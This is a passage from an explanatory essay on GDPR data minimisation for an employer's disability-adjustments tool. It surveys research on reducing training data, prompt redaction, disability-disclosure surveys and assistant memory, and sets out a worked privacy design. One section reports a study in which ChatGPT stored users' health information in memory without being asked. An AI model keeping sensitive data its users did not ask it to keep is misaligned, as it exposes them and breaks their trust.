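| ℓ, J | The loss on one row, and the average loss over all n rows | How wrong the suggestions are |
| α | The tolerance | How much worse the suggestions may get |

Testing each B requires training a new model, and 6,000 entries allow 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ choices of B, so Ganesh and colleagues used methods that look for a good choice without guaranteeing the best one. One of them, an evolutionary algorithm, starts from random choices of B, alters and combines them, and keeps those that produce the best models.

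The formula gives every entry equal weight, so deleting a job title counts as much as deleting a diagnosis. It also measures both losses on the full table X, as if the finished model would have complete information about each new person. It therefore reduces only the training data, and a vendor could satisfy it and still sell the employer a form with 40 questions.

### Broader answers

In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020), Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues at IBM looked for ways to give an existing model less information about each new person without retraining it. They trained a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple splits, to imitate the model. If the tree never distinguishes among ages 30 to 39, the model probably doesn't need to either, and a form can offer that range instead of asking for an exact age. Their program merges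 ranges until it reaches the limit on lost accuracy. If the initial ranges are already too broad to meet that limit, it restores full detail one attribute at a time, choosing those that give up the least privacy for the accuracy gained.

One of the four datasets came from a US social survey and covered the marital happiness of 24,455 people, with eight attributes each. A neural network made exactly the same predictions after the program removed marital status and merged the general happiness answers "pretty happy" and "not too happy". This change scored 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no information lost) to 1 (all of it lost). Allowing 2% of the predictions to change raised the score only to 0.19.

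The effect on privacy was much larger than those scores suggest. The 2,446 people in the test data had 2,085 different combinations of answers. The change that left every prediction intact reduced this to 2,054, and the version with the 2% allowance reduced it to 222. The paper's measure of disclosure risk, which is 1 if every record is unique, fell from 0.788 to 0.771 and then to 0.047. Requiring every prediction to stay the same would therefore have protected hardly anyone. But the 2% allowance changed the predictions for about 49 people, and whether that is acceptable depends on who they are and what the prediction is for.

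Staab and colleagues criticised the information-loss scale in their 2023 paper. Suppose a medical attribute has four possible values, and the first two mean that the patient needs medication. Merging the first two values and the last two reveals who needs it. Merging the first with the fourth and the second with the third hides this. Both groupings score 0.5, because the score depends only on how many values each group contains. Their alternative was to simulate attackers who try to reconstruct the original data, and to measure how often the attackers fail.

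They applied this to US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. The full data had 16 attributes with 196 possible values between them. Their program reduced these to 34 groups, and the model's error rate rose by only one percentage point. Ten of the 16 attributes, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary. Everyone aged 20 to 63 fell into a single age group. An attacker trying to reconstruct the original values was wrong 23% of the time on average, not much better than the 27.5% error from always guessing the most common value. On a health dataset, where the model predicted a score for patients' serious illnesses, their method also generally gave the best balance of accuracy and privacy of the methods they compared.

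An employer should keep using the same set of groups. When the simulated attacker had two leaks of the same people's data, grouped in different ways, it reconstructed more of the data than it could from either leak alone. An employer that changes the age bands on its form every year could create the same problem.

### When to stop collecting

More training data usually improves a model, but each addition tends to help less. A graph of performance against the number of records is called a learning curve. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) uses this curve to decide when a developer should stop collecting data. The paper's program, FIDO, collects a small batch of data, retrains the model, estimates the curve and checks its slope. It stops once the expected gain from further data falls below a threshold the developer has chosen.

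The hard part is forecasting the curve without collecting the data it describes. Developers often fit a single power law, in which the error is proportional to the number of records raised to a negative power. Shanmugam and colleagues' method, FIDO, fits separate power laws to an early phase with too few data, a middle phase of steady improvement, and a late phase in which the curve is almost flat. In a test on 1,500 people's ratings of businesses on Google, the right point to stop for one of the thresholds was after 41% of the data. FIDO stopped at 42%, while a single power law stopped at 61% because it projected the steady improvement of the middle phase into the flat one. A vendor using the single power law would have collected about 50% more data than it needed.

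FIDO was less reliable on small datasets. Its stopping point varied far more between runs with 500 people than with 1,500. For an employer with 600 requests, any such estimate would be rough.

Suppose, for illustration, that after training on n requests, the adjustments model makes wrong suggestions at a rate of 0.05 + n^(−1/2). More requests shrink the second term, but no number of similar requests can bring the error rate below 5%, perhaps because people leave out information the model needs.

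| Training requests | Error rate | Improvement on the row above | Improvement per 1,000 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.2% | | |
| 4,000 | 6.6% | 1.6 points | 0.53 points |
| 16,000 | 5.8% | 0.8 points | 0.07 points |

A model trained on only the employer's own 600 requests would have an error rate of 9.1%. The vendor would have to pool the requests of about 27 such employers to reach 16,000. Increasing the number of requests from 1,000 to 4,000 prevents about 16 wrong suggestions in every 1,000. Increasing it from 4,000 to 16,000 prevents another eight, but requires 12,000 more records that may reveal somebody's health.

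The curve doesn't show which of these gains is worth having. If the employer accepts an error rate two points above the floor, 2,500 requests are enough. A tolerance of one point requires 10,000, and half a point requires 40,000. A rule based on the curve's slope also depends on a chosen limit. If collection stops when another 1,000 requests would reduce the error rate by less than 0.1 points, the total is about 6,300 requests. With a limit of 0.01 points, it is about 29,000. Both limits are mathematically sound, and the choice between them determines whether another 23,000 people's records are "necessary".

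That choice is a legal judgement about how much error to tolerate, because the GDPR's necessity test has no numerical threshold. The consequences of an error should weigh heavily in it. Preventing eight errors per 1,000 hardly justifies 12,000 more health records if a wrong suggestion means that the worker picks another item from the list, but eight is serious if the tool might fail to suggest an evacuation plan to somebody who cannot use the stairs.

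Shanmugam and colleagues argue that collecting personal data in the flat phase, where more data barely improves the model, would be hard to justify as necessary. That seems right, but someone still has to decide how small an improvement counts as flat. They also note that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of data. The employer should therefore set the threshold before it sees the results, and check whether a simpler model would meet it with fewer records.

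### What language models can do without

An employer that uses a ready-made language model doesn't train one, so the question is how much of a worker's message the model needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, tested nine models on 315 real chatbot prompts, each containing at least three kinds of personal detail. For each detail, the options were to replace it with a placeholder (redaction), make it vaguer, as when "New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.", or leave it alone.

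Their program starts with the most heavily redacted version of a prompt and restores details step by step. After each attempt, it puts the real details back into the model's answer, and another language model judges whether the result is as good as the answer to the original prompt. The program stops at the first version that passes. This is the tolerance problem stated the other way round, with privacy maximised while usefulness stays above a minimum, γ (gamma).

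| Model | Redacted | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion) | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Exaone Deep (32 billion) | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion) | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 did not need most of the personal details, while the smallest model needed about 70% of them exactly as written. Size was not the only factor, since Exaone did worse than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. On 218 multiple-choice questions from medicine and law, GPT-5 tolerated redaction of 97.1% of the details and the smallest model 32.1%. These figures probably overstate how much redaction the models can tolerate, because the test included only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row.

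The models were much worse at choosing what to remove. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to choose without the step-by-step search, they mostly picked versions that revealed more than the search had found GPT-5 needed. They tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. On the medical questions, nearly all their choices revealed too much. An employer therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "use only the personal details you need" to minimise the data.

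The search is not a ready substitute because it compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the model has to receive everything before the program can establish how little would have been enough. That is fine for a benchmark but useless to a worker who wants to keep her diagnosis from the provider. She would need a program on her own laptop that predicts what to remove, and prediction went badly in the experiments.

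The models that tolerate the most redaction usually run on a provider's servers. A small model needs more of the message but can run on the worker's laptop, so no data has to leave it. If a worker writes about a flare-up of Crohn's disease, giving 70% of the details to a model on her own laptop may well be safer than sending 6% of them to a provider.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether two other language models could recover the hidden details. Depending on the dataset, the models correctly guessed 3% to 8% of the redacted details and 6% to 15% of those made vaguer. These results suggest that the hidden words are hard to recover, but the experiment did not test whether the models could deduce an illness that the worker never mentioned. That is the danger when an assistant asks a hotel for a fridge to store medication.

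The experiment also shows that "least revealing" is hard to define. At least five people compared pairs of redacted messages and said which protected privacy better. For more than half of the pairs, fewer than four in five agreed.

### Few details, high risk

Ganesh and colleagues tested whether less data means more privacy. They began with the marketing records of 11,162 bank customers. Their evolutionary algorithm did very well by their own formula. It could cut the training data to 18.75% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop.

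They then simulated an attacker who has a person's complete record and looks for its match in the reduced data. With most of the algorithms, the attacker still found almost every match in a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits after about 80% of the data had been removed. The risk fell further for the bank customers, though not always in step with the amount removed. An attacker could also fill in many of the missing entries from general statistics, because attributes are correlated. Dropping whole columns did little to prevent re-identification, since the remaining columns could still be enough to single people out.

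At work, a manager comes close to being an attacker with a complete copy of the record. She already knows a worker's job, hours and department, and perhaps two details from an "anonymous" request would tell her whose it is. In one test by Staab and colleagues, the attacker knew everything about a person except one attribute. Replacing that attribute's exact value with a broader group still made the value noticeably harder to reconstruct.

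Ganesh and colleagues also ran the evolutionary algorithm five times on the bank data, removing 75% of the entries each time. No two of the resulting datasets had more than about a quarter of their entries in common. There is therefore no single set of "necessary" data. A vendor may be able to prove that removing any of the remaining attributes makes its model worse, but another set without the health information might have worked equally well. The employer should ask whether the vendor looked for such a set.

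The remedy is to include privacy risk in the calculation instead of counting entries. When Ganesh and colleagues prioritized removing attributes with many unique values, they cut the re-identification risk for the digit data by more than half at the same accuracy. The adjustment also helped with the bank data but not with census data on employment. They think the setting they used may explain the census result. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of software that detects unusual events in video, likewise treats privacy leakage as a criterion alongside performance.

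These methods don't guarantee protection for any particular person. In the census data, Staab and colleagues' program could reduce all the attributes to 33 groups in total and still leave between 10 and 44 people with a unique combination, depending on how much weight it gave to privacy. That is a tiny share of 223,531 records, but people with rare disabilities are likely to have unusual records. An employer could apply k-anonymity, but this would merge or delete the requests from which the model could have learned most about unusual needs.

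### Collecting data to find out that they were unnecessary

A practical objection to all these methods is that the researchers started with the full data. If an employer has to collect 40 attributes to find out that it needs six, it has already collected 34 that it does not need.

With a pilot, only the participants have to give exact answers. In the census experiment, 3% of the data in full detail was enough to choose the groups almost as well as with the whole training set. Staab and colleagues suggest protecting the pilot data more strictly than a live system could, with outside audits and guaranteed deletion. But 3% of that census dataset is more than 6,000 people, while 3% of the employer's staff is 60. If one worker in 500 has a particular need, a pilot with 60 randomly chosen workers has an 89% chance of including nobody who has it. The employer would then remove a question that matters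 to some workers, because the pilot data made it look unnecessary.

A vendor could also use public data, such as published survey data, to decide whether a model needs exact ages. Goldsteen and colleagues' method requires only suitable records and the model's predictions for them, not the original training data. But censuses don't record which adjustments help someone who cannot follow a meeting when several people talk at once, so the vendor would probably still need volunteers to answer the central questions of an adjustments tool.

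A form can also ask in stages. In the hospital example in Staab and colleagues' 2025 survey, patients first give a few basic facts, and the system requests more only if the model is still uncertain, so most people disclose less. But a model tends to be uncertain about unusual cases, so a worker with a rare condition may face the most questions. Similarly, Shanmugam and colleagues found that when the program chose which film ratings to request based on its uncertainty, it took most of them from a small share of users. They recommend choosing at random, although this usually requires more data overall.

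### Losses that an average conceals

The tolerance formula uses average loss, which may be its most serious weakness for disabled people. Suppose a model works for 90% of 2,000 workers, including 18 of the 20 who use a screen reader. The vendor removes the attribute that records which software a worker uses, and the model now works for only eight of those 20. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. That drop is within a tolerance of one percentage point, so the vendor can report that the attribute was unnecessary.

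Removing rows can harm the same people by reducing their privacy. Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimisation tends to discard data that resemble the majority, because they are repetitive, and so leaves minorities more exposed in what remains. The worker with the rare condition could therefore lose privacy when rows are removed, as well as get worse suggestions from another kind of minimisation.

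A better formula sets a tolerance for each group as well as for the average:

Lₖ(g) ≤ Lₖ(full) + αₖ for every group k

Lₖ is the loss for group k, and αₖ is the tolerance for that group. In the example, accuracy for screen-reader users fell by 50 points, so the reduction would fail any sensible limit. Shanmugam and colleagues also call for checks on individual users. In each of their datasets, about 20% of people got worse predictions as the program collected more data, though some of that was noise because there were few ratings to test on. They also note that fairness can require more data about a group. The GDPR allows this because it requires data to be adequate as well as limited.

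Per-group limits are hard to apply to small groups. With 20 screen-reader users, each person accounts for five percentage points, so nobody can check whether a one-point limit is met. A vendor could enlarge the group by pooling results from many employers or paying disabled testers to try the tool. The vendor would also have to know who belongs to which group. That information is health data, and the vendor could count only the people willing to disclose it.

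## Interviews and surveys on disclosing a disability

A vendor that wants to test its model on disabled workers depends on how many have disclosed their disability. *Disabled workers' access to reasonable adjustment*, Roache's report for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), describes a poll of 1,000 disabled workers in Great Britain in early 2025. One in five had not told their employer. At that rate, an employer that knows of 80 disabled staff probably has about 20 more it doesn't know about. Workers without a permanent contract (27%) and those whose sick pay was below the statutory rate (31%) were more likely not to have told their employer.

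Of the workers who had said nothing, 56% feared repercussions. About a third thought their employer would doubt that they could do the job, 26% feared losing it, and 15% feared that the employer would tell colleagues. For 20%, one reason was that nobody had ever asked, and 19% did not know how to start the conversation. A request form might help these two groups, but it would do little for workers who fear losing their jobs.

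People who disclose a disability to their employer do not always tell everyone at work. Personnel Today's *Four in 10 with disabilities missing out due to access issues* reports a survey in which 84% of UK respondents had formally disclosed at work, but only 37% had told more junior members of their team. The CIPD, the UK's professional body for personnel managers, has published findings from interviews with more than 40 neurodivergent professionals, some of whom said that colleagues had shared their disclosures without permission.

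Disability Rights UK's *Sharing Information on Disability* (2024) reports that the most common reason for disclosing a disability is to get support or adjustments, though its respondents included students. The TUC poll suggests that workers often do not get all the adjustments they request. Of the 37% who had asked for adjustments, 36% had an employer that agreed to all of them, 44% had one that agreed to some, and 11% had one that agreed to none. Even where the employer agreed, fewer than half of the workers had all the agreed adjustments in place. Among those still waiting, 82% had asked at least four months earlier. The TUC campaigns on this issue, but an outside polling company carried out the survey.

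One worker's employer refused an adjustment until a specialist provided a further diagnosis. *If a worker chooses not to disclose their disability*, from mygov.scot, explains that workers do not need a diagnosis to get support under UK law.

For *Climate risks* (2025), EU-OSHA, the EU agency for health and safety at work, surveyed more than 28,000 workers by phone in all EU countries and three others. It found that 48% thought disclosing a mental health condition could harm their career, yet most would feel comfortable discussing their mental health with a manager. Perhaps they trust the manager more than whoever decides on promotions. In France, Cyprus, Greece and Italy, 63% to 69% thought disclosure could harm their career, whereas most workers in Sweden, Hungary and Estonia did not. The same tool for requesting adjustments could therefore get far fewer requests in France than in Sweden.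 But the survey asked what workers expect and included people with no condition to disclose, so it can't show how many workers with a condition keep it secret.

### Needs more often than diagnoses

None of these surveys covered what people say when they disclose. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) asked 12 disabled adults in the United States what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They recruited participants through disability organisations and online groups and interviewed them by video for about an hour each. Participants were aged 25 to 74, and their disabilities included blindness, hearing loss, chronic illness and limited mobility. Several worked in software or assistive technology, so they probably knew more about these systems than most users.

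Six of the 12 participants first described an instruction they had given the assistant rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant tells the assistant to leave out asterisks because they clutter screen reader output. Another had mentioned using a wheelchair when asking the assistant to suggest accessible outings, but had never named the underlying condition. That participant's employer of more than five years had never asked for the diagnosis.

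Participants named a diagnosis mainly when the task was medical or when they expected the name to save them an explanation. Naming it did not always save them one. An assistant warned a participant with spinal muscular atrophy, who cannot stand, not to stand up too quickly. Assistants also ignored plainly stated needs. One participant's saved instructions described a wheelchair and an eye tracker, but some suggestions were still unworkable. The interviews are therefore better evidence that people prefer stating their needs to naming a diagnosis than that software handles stated needs more reliably.

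The preference also has exceptions. A participant with multiple sclerosis and a related anxiety disorder discloses both conditions along with the need, because they are invisible and a request for gentle feedback might otherwise make little sense. A participant with hearing loss had told the assistant nothing about it, because typing does not require hearing. People also do not fully control what an assistant infers about them. One blind participant thought ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from material they uploaded.

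The interviewer, Atieh Taheri, uses a wheelchair and told the participants that she is disabled. This probably made them more frank, but she sometimes offered her own experiences as examples, which may have influenced a few answers.

### The assistant and the company behind it

Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, because the assistant needed the information and they did not expect it to judge them. One would rather tell an AI than a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled after learning that their passenger was blind. Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation.

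Taheri and colleagues conclude that people applied different norms to the assistant and the company. They expected the assistant to be discreet and helpful, and wanted the company to limit what information it kept and not link it to them. This is the researchers' interpretation of a small sample, and two of the three cautious participants were among the lightest users. Caution also depends on having alternatives. One of the three pointed out that many blind people have no sighted spouse or paid interpreter to ask instead.

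A larger survey found a similar divide. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, covers 622 people who use AI to describe images or read print aloud, 458 of them disabled. The survey asked whether they would prefer an AI tool or a human reader for sensitive information. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% preferred the AI. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users did, compared with 28% of the others. The foundation's *Privacy Concerns* reports that the preference for AI fell from 60% to 16% among blind and low-vision users.

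These figures undermine the assumption that disabled people will readily give up privacy for access. They don't show which change mattered more, because the second scenario introduced both sharing and a new recipient. Taheri and colleagues cite an experiment by Tran and others in which 300 ChatGPT users judged invented scenarios. Safeguards such as anonymisation influenced their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. An employer should therefore not expect a well-known vendor's name to reassure workers if the tool keeps all their data.

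At work, the employer also receives disability information, and colleagues may too. Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group*, interviewed one another about AI in their five-person university team. They noticed that someone could reveal a teammate's disability to an AI tool by asking it to make a document accessible. They recommend agreeing on norms for this, and asking people what they want disclosed before a team shares an account. A five-person team that studies accessibility isn't a typical office, but any office with a shared account has the same problem.

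### Contextual integrity and purpose limitation

Taheri and colleagues analysed their interviews using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than as secrecy. A worker who tells an occupational physician about her epilepsy expects the physician to write it down. If the same fact reaches her manager, that breaks the norms of a medical consultation, even if the fact is accurate and nobody hacked a system to get it.

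The theory describes each flow by five elements, most of which have a rough counterpart in the GDPR.

| Element | When a worker asks for captions | Closest GDPR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The worker | The identifiable person whom the data concern |
| Sender | The worker herself | Duties to inform people, which differ if someone else supplies the data |
| Recipient | The staff who arrange adjustments | The duty to tell people who will receive their data |
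| Type of information | "Needs captions in meetings" | Extra protection for health data |
| Transmission principle, or the terms of the flow | In confidence, to arrange captions | Purpose limitation and storage limitation |

Under both contextual integrity and purpose limitation, sharing information once does not free it for every later use. The compatibility test in Article 6(4) includes some of the same factors as contextual integrity, such as the context of collection and the nature of the data. Using old accommodation requests to predict absence fails both tests. Five participants said they would more readily accept a company's reuse of their data if it served a shared purpose, such as research, and nothing linked the data to them. The GDPR similarly treats scientific research as a compatible purpose, subject to safeguards.

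Purpose limitation is narrower, mainly because the controller writes the purpose. Suppose an employer deploys an assistant "to help staff draft and organise their work, using details from earlier conversations". If the assistant brings up a worker's Crohn's disease while drafting a meeting invitation, it arguably stays within that purpose. She would still find the reminder out of place, especially with a colleague looking at her screen. Data minimisation may help her, since the invitation doesn't require the diagnosis.

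The GDPR covers only automated processing and organised files, so a colleague who hears about someone's autism in conversation and repeats it at lunch breaks a norm but probably not the GDPR. A law can also permit a new use of the information that the person would consider inappropriate.

In another respect, the law is stricter than Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory starts from established norms, and some workplaces have bad ones. If managers at a company have always asked for diagnoses, for example, staff may have come to expect it. The theory allows criticism of such a custom, but Article 9 applies whatever staff expect.

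### What memory features keep

Seven of Taheri's 12 participants welcomed memory features, which saved them from explaining the same needs again. That matters a great deal to someone who types slowly. Turning memory off for everyone would therefore make an assistant less accessible to some of the people the change was meant to protect.

But the assistant also brought up information in the wrong places. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. From then on, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap. The assistant also attributed a client's details to another participant, who does research for clients. In an office, this kind of error could put one worker's disability into another's profile, which would also breach the GDPR's accuracy principle. In other cases, the assistant crossed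 a boundary that the user had deliberately set, as when it brought dietary advice from one persona into an ordinary conversation about dinner.

These accounts rely on what people noticed and remembered. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had stored in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories through the GDPR's right of access and donated them. The histories of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. About 4% of the entries followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". The system created the other 96% without a detected request, though the search would have missed requests phrased differently.

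Health information appeared in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of users, which seems to mean about 23 of the 65 people with stored memories. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT would not store sensitive information without being asked, so an employer should test a vendor's assurances about memory before relying on them.

The 35% is a rough figure because a language model labelled the entries. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74%. The model also classified only 28% of entries as personal data, which is surely too low, since almost anything stored about an account holder relates to an identifiable person. The sample was not chosen for disability, and the study did not separate work from private use.

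### Which controls people want

Four of the eight participants who discussed the idea with Taheri did not want a button on each message for choosing whether the assistant should remember it. One explained that they could not say in advance when a fact would become relevant. All five who discussed a visible record of what the assistant has stored liked the idea. Taheri had suggested several of these designs herself, so the answers are reactions to her proposals. One participant wanted the assistant to announce when it was using an earlier disclosure, and why, but nobody suggested that it should start asking users about their disabilities.

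People can't protect information about a disability by choosing what to say if a tool learns it by measuring them. Adaptive pointing software, for example, can track a person's hand movements and adjust the cursor as their abilities change. Hamidi and others interviewed older adults who had difficulty pointing for *Who Should Have Access to my Pointing Data?* (2018). The participants liked assistive tools that collect such data, but had strong preferences about how the data should be used and who should see them. *Exploring Older Adults' Attitudes Towards Privacy of Adaptive Assistive Technologies*, apparently an account of the same project, describes eight people with essential tremor, six of whom took part in a second study. In *Using a participatory activities toolkit to elicit privacy expectations*, a later paper on a set of interview activities, Hamidi, Poneres and colleagues report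 that six participants, who may well be the six from that second study, had conflicting views about whether tools should collect the data at all.

The evidence on pointing data is very thin and comes from older adults using their own computers. But concern about who receives the data is easy to understand at work, where a record of hand movements could help someone detect Parkinson's disease. If the software can adapt on the worker's own device, the employer does not need to receive that record.

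### Stated preferences and actual use

What people say they would accept can differ from what they do. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, many of whom distrusted generative AI but kept using it out of necessity. The 17% in the American survey is also a stated preference, so it does not show how many people stop using an image-reading tool once they learn that it shares their images. At work, heavy use of an adjustments tool would be poor evidence that workers accept its privacy terms, for much the same reason that their consent may not be freely given.

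The studies of assistants and image readers also come largely from the United States, where disability law and data practices differ from those in the EU. A German worker with a works council and a right to see her data might disclose more than an American one, or she might just expect more of the system, but nobody can tell from these samples.

Taheri and colleagues suggest studying disclosure as it happens, through logs or diaries. In a workplace, this would create a new record of information whose spread people wanted to limit, so researchers would have to keep that record from the employer.

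## A worked design for a workplace adjustments tool

Workers who fear repercussions will care more about who can read what they type than about which model the adjustments tool runs on. The employer with 2,000 staff should therefore settle the tool's purposes, access rights and deletion dates before choosing software. The law dictates some of these choices, regulators recommend others, and many are left to the designer. For example, the GDPR sets no retention periods in days or months, so the periods suggested here are design choices that the employer would have to justify.

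Much of the regulators' engineering advice comes from France. The CNIL's *AI system development* covers system design, dataset creation and training, but not deployment. An employer that buys a finished tool is mostly deploying it, so parts of the advice apply only by analogy. But most of the advice rests on the principle of data minimisation, which binds the employer even when it only deploys the tool.

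### Four purposes

The employer needs the tool for four purposes, and each has its own data, legal footing and end date.

| Purpose | Data fields | Basis in Article 6 | Exception in Article 9 | Who may see the data | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest adjustments | Task, difficulty, how often it happens | Legal obligation to accommodate | Employment law, 9(2)(b) | The worker | When she closes the form |
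| Deliver them | Name, need, agreed adjustments, start and review dates | Legal obligation to accommodate | Employment law, 9(2)(b) | An adjustments coordinator; the manager sees only the agreed adjustments | Her own wording after 30 days; the rest when the adjustments end |
| Prove compliance | Request date, need, decision, reason, delivery date | Legitimate interest in answering claims | Legal claims, 9(2)(f) | A legal officer, if a dispute arises | When the time limit for claims has passed |
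| Improve the suggestions | Company-wide counts of needs, adjustments and whether they helped | None needed for anonymous counts | None needed for anonymous counts | Whoever maintains the tool | No limit for anonymous counts |

The law requires the employer to specify these purposes and to tell workers what they are, what the legal basis is, and how long it will keep the data. The table layout is optional, but it makes gaps easy to spot. If a vendor proposes a new field and nobody can say which row it belongs in, the field should be left out.

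The last row is the most likely to cause trouble. The CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) treats improving an AI system as a purpose that needs its own legal basis and that the developer must disclose. No Article 9 exception other than explicit consent obviously covers improvement, so this design uses only counts to improve the system. Producing the counts still uses health data, but the employer can probably justify that as part of checking whether the adjustments it owes people work.

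### From the form to the suggestion

The intake form lists tasks (meetings, reading, travel, screen work) and has a box for what goes wrong and an optional box for what has helped before. It has no diagnosis field. The law already prohibits a compulsory diagnosis field that the employer doesn't need, and leaving out even an optional one is a design choice. If a worker's colleagues must know what to do when she has a seizure, she can book an appointment with occupational health and agree a short instruction card with them.

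The CNIL's *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024) tells developers to list the information that is irrelevant to the main use, and the uses they exclude, before they collect anything. For this tool, the irrelevant information would include diagnoses and medication, and the excluded uses would include appraisal and redundancy. Taheri and colleagues propose a similar approach for chatbots, in which the assistant recognises a stated need, confirms it and acts on it for as long as it applies, without ever asking about disability.

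People will still type diagnoses into the box, so a small program on the worker's laptop highlights words that look medical and asks her to confirm before sending them. No rule requires this filter, but under the Court of Justice's rule on mixed datasets it has little legal value unless it runs before the system stores anything. The CNIL mentions pattern matching and name-recognition software as ways to find personal data in text. For data too sensitive to store comfortably, it also suggests keeping only the characteristics a program extracts and deleting the source. Here the employer would keep "following long meetings" and delete the sentence it came from.

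A language model small enough to run on a laptop might improve the filter. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to compare redacted messages. It took 0.31 seconds to choose which of two versions revealed less, and its choices matched those of human judges 71% of the time, about as often as much larger models' choices did. But comparing two versions is easier than identifying which words the coordinator will need.

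The suggestions can also come from software on the laptop, or from a server that the employer isolates from the internet and that keeps no text. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that matches the risk but lets the designer choose the location. Starting in the cloud and moving to the laptop later is a poor plan because, as *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* warns, the move would not remove information already released. Since the employer manages the laptop, local processing protects the worker only if monitoring software and automatic backups do not capture the form.

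How much the software may decide is a separate choice. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes several levels of autonomy in its 2026 guidance on AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks themselves. The most cautious level, where the agent proposes and a human operates, suits this tool. The tool proposes adjustments, the worker picks some, and the coordinator decides. The law requires human involvement at least for refusals, because Article 22 generally forbids decisions by software alone that seriously affect someone.

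The program sorts each request into a category and will sometimes get this wrong, for instance by filing a problem with concentration under hearing. Workers have a legal right to correct inaccurate data. Taheri and colleagues would also show people whatever a system has inferred about their disability or needs, so that they can confirm, correct or discard it. This tool shows workers the category before they send the request. It never infers a condition, since none of the four purposes requires one.

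### Who can open what

Occupational health keeps its records in a separate store with its own encryption keys. The occupational-medicine exception requires professional secrecy, and the separate keys are a design choice for meeting that requirement. The UK regulator, the ICO, likewise advises employers under UK law to give managers access only to the health information their role requires. Data used to test the tool for bias would need another separate store.

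The manager's screen shows the agreed adjustment and its dates. It has no field for the reason, no history and no search function. Article 25(2) requires access to be restricted by default, but it does not prescribe a particular screen design.

Purpose tags can enforce these limits inside the database. Each field carries a tag for the purpose it serves, and every program or user that requests a field must state a purpose. The database releases the field only if

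- the stated purpose matches the field's tag,
- the user's role is on the list for that purpose, and
- the deletion date has not passed.

If someone connects a performance dashboard that requests the "need" field for appraisal, the tool returns nothing, because no field has an appraisal tag. The data protection officer must approve any change that adds one. The GDPR requires purpose limitation, and tags are an optional way of achieving it. They don't prevent a coordinator with proper access from pasting a worker's request into an email.

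The tool needs two logs. The fault log contains times, error codes and random request numbers, but no text, and the system deletes each entry after 14 days. The access log records who opened which file. Deleting its entries after 14 days would erase evidence of a colleague's snooping, so the employer keeps them for six months, in line with the CNIL's general advice to keep logs for six months to a year. Few people should be able to read the access log, since an entry showing that occupational health opened someone's file is itself revealing.

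The contract forbids the vendor from training models on workers' requests. The law already prohibits this by default, because the vendor, as a processor, may act only on the employer's instructions. The AEPD cites retraining language models as an example of a vendor using data for purposes unrelated to the customer's, and expects the customer to check the terms of service for such uses.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published as a draft for consultation in July, would prevent most vendors from treating requests as anonymous because they carry codes instead of names. Anyone who handles data on a controller's behalf would have to assess from the controller's perspective whether the data are anonymous. If the employer can identify the workers, the requests are therefore personal data for the vendor too. The draft gives the example of a retailer that sends excerpts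 of customer records to an agency for analysis.

The adjustments tool has no memory between sessions. The decision is harder for general office assistants, because memory spares disabled workers from explaining the same need every week. The CNIL's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note written with France's advisory council on AI, recommends partitioning the memory of AI agents by design so that data do not accumulate. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright highlights the note's distinction between data in a request, which the system deletes after completing the task, and data it keeps between exchanges. An employer could leave memory off by default and let a worker save instructions such as "use short paragraphs" on her own device.

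Taheri and colleagues would label each stored fact with the context it came from, so that a diagnosis mentioned in a question about medication does not appear in a meeting invitation. They would also have the assistant announce when it uses a stored fact.

### One request, from start to finish

A payroll clerk opens the form and types "I lose track in long meetings since they changed my tablets". The filter highlights the last five words. She doesn't think the coordinator needs them, so she deletes them. The program matches "meetings" and "lose track" to the category "following long meetings" and offers an agenda beforehand, live captions, a break every 45 minutes and a written list of decisions. She chooses the breaks and the list. Three days later the coordinator phones her, agrees to both, and sends the manager an instruction.

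| When | Her laptop | Coordinator | Manager | Vendor hosting the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, while she types | The full sentence, including the tablets | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Day 1, after she sends it | A copy of what she sent | Her name, "I lose track in long meetings", the category, her two choices | Nothing | An encrypted record; log entries without text |
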